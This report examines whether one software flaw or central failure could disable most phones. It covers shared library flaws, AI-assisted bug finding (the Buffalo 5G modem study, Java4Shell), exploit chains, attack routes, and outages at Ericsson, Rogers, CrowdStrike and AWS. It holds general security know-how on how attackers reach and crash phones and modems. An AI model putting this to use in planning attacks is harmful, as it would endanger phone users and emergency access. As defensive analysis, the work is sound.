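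Running different software versions protects phones against recent errors more than old ones. Phones with older software do not have a mistake that a programmer made last year, but nearly every phone may have a ten-year-old mistake that nobody has noticed, whatever its version. This is a reason to take AI-assisted searches seriously, because they can find old flaws. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) reports that the PHP flaws researchers found with AI models in October 2026 had gone unnoticed for more than a decade.

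The mix of phones also varies by country. More than half of American smartphone users have an iPhone. In Africa, about half of new smartphones come from Transsion, a Chinese company. A flaw in Transsion's own software could affect a large share of the phones in Lagos, but only a small share worldwide.

Phones vary less in their modems, which run the baseband software. MediaTek and Qualcomm supply the modems for well over half the world's smartphones, and Samsung, Unisoc, Huawei and Apple supply most of the rest. Apple used Qualcomm modems in its recent iPhones until 2025, when it began to replace them with its own. A flaw in a Qualcomm modem could therefore affect both iPhones and Android phones, as some 5G modem flaws disclosed in 2023 did. But each supplier has sold many generations of modem, and the software differs between generations.

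### An image library on both sides

The best example of a flaw shared by Android and iOS was in libwebp, a free library (ready-made code that other programs can include) that displays pictures in Google's WebP format. Chrome, Firefox, Android and iOS all used it. So did Signal, Slack and many other desktop apps, often with their own copies.

In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, examined the iPhone of an employee of a civil-society organisation in Washington. It found that attackers had used a malicious image to install the spyware Pegasus without the owner touching anything. Apple released a fix on 7 September, and Google fixed Chrome four days later. Google first described the flaw as a Chrome problem, and the wider software industry took about two more weeks to understand that the flaw was in libwebp and that hundreds of other programs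 needed an update. Android's fix came in October.

Billions of devices had the faulty code, which is about as close as any known flaw has come to meeting the first premise. But the attackers' exploit worked on iPhones. It had to get past Apple's barriers around incoming messages, and Android's are different, so an attack on Android phones would have needed a good deal of separate work. Spyware buyers also want a phone to keep working, because they can't collect data from it once it stops. So although the case is good evidence that most of the world's phones can share one error, it is poor evidence that one attack could stop them.

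### An estimate of exposed phones

The points above can go into one multiplication:

exposed phones = all phones × operating-system share × share with the component × share on an affected version × share reachable

This example assumes 6 billion phones and a flaw in an Android component. Android runs on 72% of phones. If 60% of those have the component, 50% of those run an affected version, and an attacker can reach 30% of the phones running that version before a fix arrives, the attacker can reach about 390 million phones, or 6.5% of the total. Only Android's share is measured. The other percentages are guesses, and the table below shows which of them matter most.

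| Change to the starting figures | Exposed phones |
| --- | --- |
| None | 390 million |
| iPhones have the same flaw, in the same proportions (0.72 becomes 1) | 540 million |
| Every Android phone has the component (0.6 becomes 1) | 650 million |
| Every version has the flaw (0.5 becomes 1) | 780 million |
| The attacker can reach every affected phone (0.3 becomes 1) | 1.3 billion |
| The attacker can reach only 3% of them | 39 million |
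| Every phone of every kind has the flaw, and the attacker can reach 30% | 1.8 billion |

The attacker's reach has the most room to grow and is the hardest factor to estimate. A flaw that needs a text message exposes phones whose numbers the attacker has and whose operators do not block the message. A flaw that needs the owner to open a web page exposes far fewer phones in a day. In the last row, every phone has the flaw, but 70% are still not exposed. To expose more than half of all phones through Android alone, the other three shares would each have to be about 89%.

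A flaw in iPhones would also reach about 390 million phones, assuming that iPhones have 27% of the market, all of them contain the flawed component, 80% run an affected version, and the attack reaches the same 30% of those. This matches the Android figure because iPhones' greater uniformity offsets Apple's smaller market share. iPhone owners would be more likely to be affected, though, because 390 million is 24% of all iPhones but only 9% of Android phones.

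Each percentage has to describe the phones left after the previous step. If the component is mostly in cheap phones, which seldom get updates, then perhaps 80% of the phones that have it run an affected version, not 50%, and the total rises to about 620 million. The starting estimate may also be too high, because some of the 6 billion are basic handsets that run neither system. Counting only the 4.8 billion people who use mobile internet on their own device lowers it to about 310 million.

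The starting figure of 6.5% is below the 9.5% threshold that Wang and colleagues found, so a virus that spread only through address books would stay within isolated groups of phones. This offers little reassurance, because doubling any one of the last three shares (or raising the component's share to its maximum of 1) would bring the figure above or close to the threshold.

A flaw that affects only a small share of machines can still do great harm if those machines are important. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 crashed less than 1% of Windows computers, but many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals. In *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage*, Struckman connects the failure with the 2003 warning and notes that it affected only machines running two popular products together, Windows and CrowdStrike's software.

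### Log4Shell

Servers, which answer requests from phones and other machines, are less numerous than phones, but each one matters more. In December 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell became public in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. The flaw was simple to exploit and received the maximum severity score of 10. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called it one of the most serious she had seen in her career, and officials at the agency thought hundreds of millions of devices might have it.

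The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, published its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) seven months later. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It cautioned that companies did not have to report attacks and that no authoritative source tracked them. Some attacks will therefore have gone unrecorded, but an outage of national payments or phone networks would have been hard to miss.

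Part of the explanation is the size of the response. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding. The board still expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer, because many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j. Log4Shell is therefore strong evidence that a flaw can be almost everywhere and take years to remove, but much weaker evidence that such a flaw would shut everything down.

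### Java4Shell

On 17 November 2026 Calif, the security company behind the WeChat worm, announced another Java flaw, which it named after Log4Shell. The flaw was in OpenJDK, the software that most Java programs need to run. An attacker could use it to take over a server without a password, and Calif showed this on several products, including Keycloak, which handles logins for other systems. Otto (2026), in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, reported that the researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in about an hour with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for less than $200 in computing costs. AI agents then produced most of Calif's exploits nearly on their own.

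Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) cites an IBM figure that Java powers 90% of Fortune 500 companies. This is the share of these large American companies that use Java somewhere, not the share of their computers that have the flaw or that an outsider can reach.

*Java4Shell* (Arntz, 2026) lists what an attacker needs, and the conditions are similar to those in the formula for phones, but for servers. The server must have a fairly recent Intel or AMD processor with a particular set of instructions, run a recent version of OpenJDK, and accept the right kind of data from outside. The attacker also needs an exploit for that particular application, since Calif says no universal one exists. Oracle, which maintains Java, therefore described the flaw as difficult to exploit and scored it 8.1 out of 10, while Calif gave it 9.2 on a newer version of the scale.

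The affected processors are common in the servers that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). But the flaw does not affect ARM processors, which practically every phone uses. It also does not affect standard versions of Java 8 and 11, which many companies still use. Being years behind on updates protected some systems, because the faulty code did not reach Java 17 until January 2023, according to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026).

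The need for a separate exploit is less of an obstacle to causing an outage than to taking over devices. CrowdSec notes that tools for crashing an affected Java program were public by the day after the announcement, while Calif has not published its takeover methods. Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported attempts within two days but no confirmed success. Between 25 and 29 November, more than 16,000 of CrowdSec's monitoring systems recorded a single matching request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe.

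Two weeks is a short time for this repair, which is awkward because many commercial products contain their own copy of Java. CISA told organisations to look for those copies too (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*). A user had publicly reported unexplained crashes caused by the flaw on 9 June, but a fix took 161 days to appear. Anyone who worked out the cause of the crashes in the meantime would have had a zero-day.

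### Independent programs with the same mistakes

One possible remedy for shared flaws is to have different teams write separate programs for the same job. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested how well this works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases.

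The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 cases in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. Students on opposite sides of the country had made the same mistakes, mostly because certain parts of the problem were hard and led students to the same wrong answer.

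Phone makers are in a similar position. Modems from MediaTek and Qualcomm must follow the same published standards to work on the same networks, and a passage that confuses one company's engineers may well confuse the other's. Using both suppliers therefore reduces the risk of a shared flaw by less than it would if the two companies' mistakes were independent.

Writing programs independently still reduces how many fail together. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no test case made more than eight of the 27 programs fail. But they chose their cases at random, and an attacker who knew of a case that made eight fail would use it every time.

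## From one flaw to a disabled phone

A flaw shared by hundreds of millions of phones causes an outage only if attackers can reach it and use it to stop the phones from working (the second and third premises). Phone makers have worked hardest to keep spies and thieves from taking control of phones, but crashing a phone is easier. Their good record against takeovers is therefore weaker evidence that they can prevent outages than it first appears.

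### Why control usually takes several flaws

Suppose an attacker sends a picture that a messaging app mishandles, letting the attacker run code inside that app. On many older computers, that code could have read all of the user's files. On a modern phone, it is confined to a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keeps each app away from the system and from other apps' data. According to Google's *Android Security 2015 Year in Review*, Android treats every app as a separate user, much like people with separate accounts on one computer. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, enforces the separation. To get out of the sandbox, the attacker needs a second flaw, usually in the kernel or in a program with more privileges than the app.

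An attacker often faces two more barriers. Phones randomise where they put code and data in memory, so the attacker may need another flaw that reveals the locations. The phone also checks its maker's digital signature on the system software every time it starts, so changes to the running system are usually lost at the next restart unless another flaw defeats the check.

Security researchers call such a series an exploit chain. The chains that spyware companies use against iPhones cost millions of dollars and target very few people, according to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 article about the company's newest defence. Fixing one flaw can make the rest of the chain useless.

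A crash may need only the first flaw, but its effect depends on where that flaw is. If an app crashes, the owner can reopen it. If the kernel crashes, the whole phone restarts. If the baseband crashes, the phone loses the mobile network but otherwise works. An attacker can disable a phone with one flaw only if the flaw is in a part that the phone cannot run without and that processes data from strangers.

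Such flaws exist, and some give control as well. Schneier on Security's *Impressive iPhone Exploit* (2020) describes one that researcher Ian Beer found in the iPhone's kernel, in code that lets nearby Apple devices exchange files. The kernel itself read the incoming radio messages, so an attacker had no sandbox to escape. Beer could take over an iPhone through Wi-Fi without its owner touching it, and an exploit could have spread from one phone to the next. Apple had patched the flaw months before he published the details.

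### Five ways to reach a phone

How an attacker gets to a flaw largely determines how many phones they can reach at once. The numbers in this table are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Phones within reach | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text or app message | Phone numbers or account names | Up to billions, in principle | The operator or the app's owner |
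| Web page | Visitors | Up to millions a day on a popular site | The site's owner or the browser's maker |
| Nearby radio | A transmitter within range | From a handful to a few thousand per transmitter | Whoever finds the transmitter |
| Operator's network | Access to the operator's systems | All its subscribers, from thousands to about a billion | The operator |
| App or system update | Access to a company that delivers updates | Every phone that company serves | That company or the phone's maker |

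Messages are the most worrying route to a disabled phone, because a phone processes many of them before its owner does anything. Researchers from Pennsylvania State University demonstrated at a 2025 security conference that a text message could crash the modems of some phones, according to a summary republished by CySecStream (2026). An operator can filter malicious texts once its engineers know what to look for. Filtering is harder in encrypted apps, because the company that runs the app cannot read the messages and may have to change the app instead. Signal, an encrypted app, holds back messages from unknown senders until the user accepts them, which removes most of an attacker's potential targets.

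A harmful web page can affect a phone only when someone visits it. An attacker can reach visitors faster by breaking into a popular site or buying advertisements, but the site's owner can take the page down and browser makers can warn people away from it.

Radio attacks are hard to block from a distance and hard to scale up. If one fake mast captured every phone within 500 metres, an attacker would need about 2,000 masts to cover Greater London. People would have to install and power each one, and engineers could trace its signal.

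An attacker inside an operator's network could reach far more phones. The Hacker News reported that researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had used AI agents to find dozens of flaws in core-network software. They examined seven open-source programs. Most large operators buy their core networks from companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, so the result is only weak evidence about commercial networks.

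Updates can reach many phones without any flaw in the phones themselves. In 2015 a company that delivered system updates, mainly in Southeast Asia, also took money from advertisers to install apps remotely. Through this service it put Ghost Push, a family of hostile apps, on many phones. Google logged more than 3.5 billion installation attempts, often hundreds on the same phone, and estimated that Ghost Push reached about four million phones at most. Google and its partners later cut that number by more than 90%.

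### The Buffalo study

When a 5G phone connects to a mast, the two exchange several messages before the phone confirms that the mast is genuine. During that short time, a fake mast can send the phone instructions. In *Semantics Over Syntax*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the University at Buffalo and Texas A&M University, looked for instructions that would crash the phone's modem.

Earlier researchers had mostly sent garbled or randomly altered messages. The Buffalo team sent messages that were correctly formed but contradicted themselves, like a hotel booking in which both dates are valid but the departure comes before the arrival. A program that checks each date separately will accept the booking and may fail later, when it tries to count the nights.

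To write such messages, the researchers needed to know which settings depend on each other. The 5G standard describes these dependencies in ordinary English across thousands of pages. The team's software collected passages that mentioned two settings together, and the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to check whether the text stated a rule connecting them. Each answer had to either quote evidence for a rule or state that there was none. The model processed 11,005 pairs of settings in about 83 minutes and produced 217 candidate rules. Conventional software then checked the rules and generated messages that each broke one of them.

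The researchers therefore used the AI model to read the standard, not to choose targets or attack phones. They took simpler rules, such as the highest value allowed for a setting, from the standard's formal definitions without using AI.

They tested eight phones in a laboratory with no outside mobile coverage and found seven new flaws, three in MediaTek modems and four in Qualcomm's. Six of the seven involved the kind of rule the AI model had extracted. The seventh, which MediaTek rated high severity, came from the simpler checks. The messages crashed the modems, and in many cases the phone could not reconnect until somebody restarted it. Until then, its owner could not make calls, including emergency calls, over the mobile network.

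In the university's announcement of 11 May, *AI spots hidden security flaws in hundreds of 5G smartphone models*, Page (2026) reported that more than 540 models were affected. The researchers counted 542 models that use one of the 64 affected chipsets, but did not test them all. The count doesn't show how many phones are affected, because a model can sell a few thousand units or tens of millions.

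An attacker would also need a fake mast close enough for phones to connect to it instead of a real one. The equipment is cheap and the software is free, so a capable amateur could probably disrupt a station or a stadium. Keeping a city offline would take a large organisation, because the phones work again once they restart outside the fake mast's range. Huang and colleagues did not study large-scale attacks.

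MediaTek released patches for its three flaws. Qualcomm confirmed two of its four and was still reviewing the others when the researchers submitted their paper. The companies paid the researchers $16,000 in rewards. The researchers have since found more modem flaws in Apple and Google devices and are working with both companies to fix them. Phones that no longer receive updates will keep the flaws.

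Researchers have found similar flaws without AI, so the result is less of a break with the past than "AI spots hidden security flaws" suggests. Singapore University of Technology and Design's *5Ghoul Vulnerabilities Haunt Qualcomm MediaTek* (2023) describes 14 5G flaws that researchers found by altering messages at random. They affected up to 714 phone models, according to The Edge Singapore's *"High severity" security flaws found in 5G Qualcomm chips*. In *LLFuzz*, Hoang, Oh and colleagues (2025) found 11 more on 15 phones, in modems from Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Apple.

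When the researchers tested the Buffalo method on a simulated phone, it needed 1,458 tests and less than a day, while a systematic search through possible values needed 30,600 tests and 16 days. Together, the three studies are good evidence that flaws which crash modems are common and fairly easy to find. Most of these attacks need a nearby transmitter, but some modem flaws can be exploited without one. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* reports that the company's own researchers have taken control of Pixel phones' modems over the internet.

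### Stagefright and Broadpwn

Two older flaws came closer to the scale the claim requires. In 2015 Joshua Drake, a researcher at the security company Zimperium, announced a group of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that processes video. Android began processing a video message as soon as it arrived, so an attacker needed only the victim's phone number. Android Authority's *Android security scares are all hype, no substance, suggests Google engineer* (2017) repeats an estimate that about a billion devices were at risk.

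At first it was unclear whether anyone could use the flaws on newer phones, which randomised their memory better. Isosceles' *The Legacy of Stagefright*, written by a former member of Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, describes how his colleagues wrote an exploit that worked on these phones. It guessed a memory location, and each wrong guess crashed Android's media service. The service restarted after five seconds, so the exploit could guess again, and it took between 30 seconds and an hour to succeed. It then controlled only the media service, though that had access to the camera and microphone.

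Mass exploitation did not follow. In its review of 2015, Google said it knew of no successful attack on a real user's phone, although it had heard that hacking toolkits included Stagefright exploits. In February 2017 Android's head of security, Adrian Ludwig, said there were still no confirmed infections. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, and it might have missed a careful spy, but it would have noticed an attack that disabled millions of phones.

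In 2017, Nitay Artenstein of Exodus Intelligence presented Broadpwn, a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi chips. Most high-end phones used these chips, including every iPhone since the iPhone 5 and Samsung's Galaxy phones from the S3 to the S8. PhoneArena's *Google and Apple patch Wi-Fi vulnerability* put the number of exposed phones at roughly a billion. *Broadpwn* (Artenstein, 2017) explains that the chip was an easier target than the main processor because it did not randomise its memory layout. An attacker within Wi-Fi range could take over the chip without the owner doing anything, and Artenstein built a worm that used one phone's chip to attack the next.

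The paper's abstract says that the attack could run code on the phone's main processor, but McLellan (2017), in *BROADPWN*, reports that the researchers controlled only the Wi-Fi chip. If McLellan is right, the worm could have spread between phones without being able to disable them. No outbreak is on record. Artenstein had told the companies about the flaw first, and eWeek reported that both Apple and Google released patches before his talk.

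The two cases show that a billion phones can be exposed to an attack that works without any action by their owners. They are weaker evidence that phones are safe from outages, because nobody is known to have tried to cause one this way. Neither flaw was well suited to causing an outage. A message that only crashed the media service would have interrupted videos for five seconds, and a crashed Wi-Fi chip resets after a brief loss of connection, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Demonstrate Broadpwn Hack Of Millions Of Android And iOS Devices*. An attacker who wanted lasting damage would have needed further flaws, and probably different exploits for different models.

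### Four grades of damage

How much a disabled phone matters depends on how long it takes to repair.

| Damage | Repair | Likely time for one phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single crash | The phone restarts, or its owner restarts it | Seconds or minutes |
| Repeated crash | Somebody removes the cause or blocks the attack | Minutes to days |
| Damaged system software | The owner or a technician reinstalls it | An hour or more, plus the wait for help |
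| Ruined hardware | The owner gets a new phone or a new circuit board | Days to months |

Most one-flaw attacks belong in the first row. They move to the second if the attacker keeps sending the harmful message, or if the phone saves it and reads it again at every start. This happened by accident in 2020, when a landscape photograph made some Android phones crash repeatedly after their owners set it as wallpaper. Some people had to erase their phones to make them usable again. The photograph affected only people who chose it, but a message that behaved the same way would not need the owner's cooperation.

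The two worst grades normally require control, because the attacker has to change or erase software that the phone protects. No attack is known to have done this to phones on a large scale, so the best evidence comes from other devices.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected homes and businesses across Europe to a Viasat satellite. According to Viasat, they entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the computers that managed the modems, and sent commands that overwrote essential data in the modems' memory. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept generating electricity. The EU, the United States and Britain blamed Russia.

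Viasat said the modems were not permanently damaged and that a factory reset could restore them. It still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors in the first five weeks. A repair that is possible in a workshop may be impractical in thousands of separate homes, so damage of the third grade can take as long to recover from as damage of the fourth.

The second attack did ruin hardware. Over 72 hours from 25 to 27 October 2023, somebody disabled home routers belonging to one American internet provider. *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024), an investigation by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team at the telecommunications company Lumen, found that 49% of the provider's modems had disappeared from the internet. Customers had to replace the disabled devices, and many lived in rural areas with few alternatives for internet service. TheBlaze reported that more than 600,000 devices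 were affected, although Black Lotus Labs now says only "hundreds of thousands". Black Lotus Labs concluded with high confidence that the attackers had deliberately installed harmful firmware, the software built into a device, to cause an outage. It did not identify the attackers or establish how they first got in.

These attacks show that some attackers are willing to destroy communications equipment in large numbers, and that doing so takes days at most. Each attack affected only one company's customers. The larger one, on routers, hit less than 1/600 as many devices as the 390 million phones estimated earlier to be exposed. Phones are also harder to damage than home routers, which often have weak passwords, old software and no effective signature check.

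If an attack on phones reached the worst grades, the number of phones affected would matter as much as the damage to each one. If 390 million phones needed their software reinstalled and a technician could do 16 a day, 100,000 technicians would need about eight months. Many owners could do the job themselves with a computer and instructions, which might shorten this to weeks. Replacing the same number of phones would take about four months of the world's production, even if factories made nothing else and every affected country could afford them.

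### What the defences prevent

Many of the flaws in exploit chains are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Programmers using the older languages C and C++ have to avoid these errors themselves. Rust, a newer language, catches most of them before the program runs, and Google has been using it for more and more of Android.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety errors fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Google's older C and C++ code had about 1,000 such vulnerabilities per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, which it fixed before release, so it estimates a rate of 0.2 per million lines. A rate based on a single error is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would still be about 500 times lower than the rate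 for the older code.

Modems have benefited much less. The Pixel 10 is the first Pixel phone with any Rust in its modem, and that code only reads the replies when the modem looks up an internet address. Google describes the rest of the modem's software as mostly memory-unsafe. TechSpot considers a complete rewrite unrealistic in the near term because suppliers have built up their code over decades and keep much of it secret.

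Rust would not have prevented all of the Buffalo crashes anyway. In several of them, a built-in check stopped the modem's software because its settings made no sense. Programmers include such checks, in Rust too, because carrying on could be more dangerous than stopping. To prevent these crashes, the software has to reject the contradictory message at the start, which requires somebody to have thought of the contradiction.

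Apple has added a further defence to its processors, called Memory Integrity Enforcement. It gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program has to present the right tag to use that block. If the tag is wrong, the hardware blocks the access and the operating system can close the program. Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware companies had used, but could not get any of them to work on protected devices, even after swapping in new flaws.

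That is a strong result, but Apple was testing its own product. The protection began with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025, so most older iPhones lack it. In May 2026 Calif, the company behind the WeChat worm, announced a kernel exploit that worked on a Mac with the same protection.

For outages, the more important limit is that a blocked attack can still crash the program it targets, as it can with memory randomisation. If that program is the kernel, the phone restarts. These defences therefore make the two worst grades of damage much harder to cause but do little to prevent the mildest.

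Google addressed both problems after Stagefright. It began releasing security patches every month and divided the media service into smaller parts with fewer privileges, so an attacker who took over one would gain less. It also began testing the code with huge numbers of altered files to find crashes before attackers did. Eight years later, Isosceles knew of no serious remote exploit against the media code since Stagefright, although Project Zero had carried out similar attacks on Android's code for video calls and images.

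The last defence is a way to restore a disabled phone. An iPhone keeps its first start-up instructions in memory that nobody can rewrite, so an owner can normally connect it to a computer and reinstall the system even if everything else is damaged. Many Android phones keep two copies of the system and can return to the old one if an update will not start. Android can also reset some settings automatically when it detects repeated crashes, and gives the owner the option to erase the phone if that fails.

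These methods work well for individual phones, but nobody has tested them on hundreds of millions at once. Reinstalling usually requires a working computer and a download of several gigabytes, and many people have neither a computer besides their phone nor a recent backup. Until the phone's maker releases a patch, an attacker can disable the restored phone again.

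## Updates, certificates and core networks as single points of failure

An attacker who targets phones directly has to reach each one, but some central systems already have trusted access to millions of devices. When a company's update server offers a new file, the devices download and install it, often before their owners know about it. Other central systems, such as an operator's core network, provide a service the devices cannot work without. An attacker who breaks into a few of these well-guarded systems could disrupt millions of devices without finding a flaw they share or spreading anything between them.

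Several such systems have failed by accident since 2018, and the companies and regulators have published detailed reports on what happened.

### An expired certificate in Ericsson's software

A digital certificate is a small file that lets a computer prove its identity to others and encrypt what it sends them. Other computers should reject it after its expiry date. Ericsson, a Swedish company that supplies phone networks around the world, had built a certificate into the software of a core-network machine that tracks each phone's location and controls its connection. The certificate expired at 4.30 am British time on 6 December 2018.

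At that moment the British operator O2 lost its data services. Its 25 million customers had trouble with data, calls and messages for almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), the investigation report by the British regulator Ofcom. In Japan, SoftBank's 4G network failed nine minutes after the certificate expired. According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), every Ericsson machine of this type in its Tokyo and Osaka centres stopped working. Ericsson told SoftBank that the same software had failed at the same time at operators in 11 countries.

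The certificate only encrypted a link that the machine used to monitor its own health, according to SoftBank's slides for Japan's communications ministry. When the certificate expired, the monitoring stopped. The machine treated this as a serious fault and restarted, which could not help because the certificate was still out of date. Phones that had lost 4G then switched to the older 3G network and overloaded it. The failure affected about 30.6 million lines for nearly four and a half hours, and The Japan Times (2018) reported that people could not call the fire brigade or an ambulance.

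SoftBank had designed its centres in eastern and western Japan to back each other up, but they ran the same software and failed together. Alarms came in from so much equipment that the engineers first suspected the transmission lines, and they took two and a quarter hours to trace the fault to the Ericsson machines. Service returned after they reinstalled the previous version of the software, which did not contain the certificate. At O2, engineers needed about 12 hours to find a working fix, and then restored services in stages to avoid overloading the network.

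Neither operator knew about the expiry date. Ofcom considered O2's testing robust and found that O2 had not breached its duties. SoftBank had introduced the new software gradually, running it alongside the old version for about six weeks in spring 2018, and the new software had worked for nine months.

The accident shows that one flaw can stop phone networks in several countries at once. But O2 and SoftBank together had about 56 million lines, roughly 1% of the world's mobile subscribers. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) said the fault was in only two versions of the software, and that most affected operators had restored service the same day.

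### A deleted filter at Rogers

The Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, landline and internet services just before 5 a.m. on 8 July 2022. The outage cut off more than 12 million customers, and full service took 26 hours to return. *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review by the consultancy Xona Partners, explains the cause.

Rogers was on the sixth step of a seven-step upgrade to its core network when staff deleted a filter while tidying up the settings. Routers direct internet traffic and tell each other which routes are available. The filter had limited how much of this information reached Rogers' core routers. Without it, they received more routes than they could handle and crashed within minutes. Rogers had not set a maximum number of routes for them to accept, which could have prevented the crash.

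The company originally rated the upgrade high risk. After the first five steps went well, its risk-scoring program lowered the rating to "Low", so staff did not have to test the sixth step in a laboratory or get approval from more senior managers.

Engineers normally repair distant routers through a management network. At Rogers, this network depended on the core that had just failed, so staff had to travel to the routers. Many could not phone each other because they were Rogers customers, and the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards. Without the routers' error logs, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had also made several other changes that night, so it was hard for them to know which one to undo.

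Emergency calls to 911 failed as well. Rogers' masts were still working, so a phone could stay connected to a mast that could not pass on its call. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test emergency roaming on other networks for this situation. Rogers has since given its engineers a separate management network and limited the number of routes its core routers accept. It also decided to build a separate core for mobile service, so that one failure would not stop all its services.

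### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel and starts early, so it can catch malicious programs that also start early. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files that describe new attack methods. On 19 July 2024, one of these files made Windows crash.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), files of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about what the computer was doing, but Falcon supplied only 20. The tests and earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never had to look it up. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing item, read memory outside its list, and crashed the whole computer.

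CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that crashed every time they started. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start the computer in safe mode, a basic version of Windows, and delete the file. Staff had to do this one computer at a time unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Ten days after the accident, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike had returned to about 99% of its earlier level.

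The accident combined the worst features of a single point of failure and a common-mode failure. One central mistake disabled millions of computers, and people then had to repair them one at a time.

Phones also receive software components from a central source. In March 2021 a faulty change to WebView, which Android apps use to display web content, made Gmail and many other apps crash on phones around the world. The phones themselves still worked, so Google was able to send them a fix within a day. An update that stopped phones from starting would be much harder to reverse.

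### An empty address record at Amazon

The outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began shortly before midnight, Pacific time, on 19 October 2025. Computers in its northern Virginia region could not find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS customers use and some of AWS's own services depend on.

DNS translates a service's name into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how DynamoDB's DNS entry became empty. AWS used three copies of a program to update the addresses, so that one could fail without causing trouble. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then replaced the newer list with its own. The other copy, which was clearing out old lists, deleted that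 list while it was in use, removing all of DynamoDB's addresses.

The automatic system could not repair the entry. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2.25 am, but the disruption continued for about another 12 hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with them and tried to reconnect to them all, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers had to reduce the load and restart parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks removed working machines until engineers turned off that function.

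Virtual servers that customers had already started kept running, and copies of databases in other regions remained available. Regional separation therefore protected much of AWS, but not all of it. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not use Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it depended on a login service in Virginia. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Customers in Europe could therefore lose an app even if every European data centre was working.

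### Which outages crossed borders

The table adds four more recent outages, none of which the companies attributed to an attack.

| Outage | Cause | Reach | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT&T, 22 February 2024 | Wrongly configured equipment added to the network | More than 125 million devices, in every US state | At least 12 hours |
| Azure, 29 October 2025 | Faulty customer settings that crashed servers | Customers worldwide | More than 8 hours |
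| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file larger than the software could accept | Websites worldwide | About 3 hours for most traffic, almost 6 in total |
| Verizon, 14 January 2026 | A software problem, according to Verizon | Customers across the United States | About 10 hours |

AT&T, Verizon and Rogers each lost service across a country, but other operators' networks kept working. The Azure and Cloudflare outages crossed borders because both companies apply the same changes to their services worldwide. Of the phone outages, only Ericsson's reached several countries, and the affected operators shared its software. This makes suppliers a more plausible route to an international phone outage than any single operator.

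AT&T undid the original mistake in less than two hours, but its network had disconnected every device to stop the fault from spreading. When the network came back, millions of phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed it. The US communications regulator, the FCC, counted more than 92 million blocked voice calls and more than 25,000 failed calls to 911 in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). AT&T restored its network for emergency services first, by 5 a.m.

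Protective measures made several of these failures worse. AT&T's network disconnected its customers, Ericsson's machines restarted when their monitoring stopped, and AWS's health checks removed working machines. A small fault can therefore cause a large outage without damaging any equipment. The equipment is usually intact once engineers remove the cause, which helps explain why none of the accidents at phone operators lasted much longer than a day.

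SoftBank and Rogers spent about half of that time finding the cause, and O2 spent a similar share of its outage looking for a fix. An attacker could lengthen this stage by deleting records or causing a second fault as a distraction. An unrelated fault had this effect at Cloudflare, where engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's separately hosted status page went down at the same time (Cloudflare, 2025).

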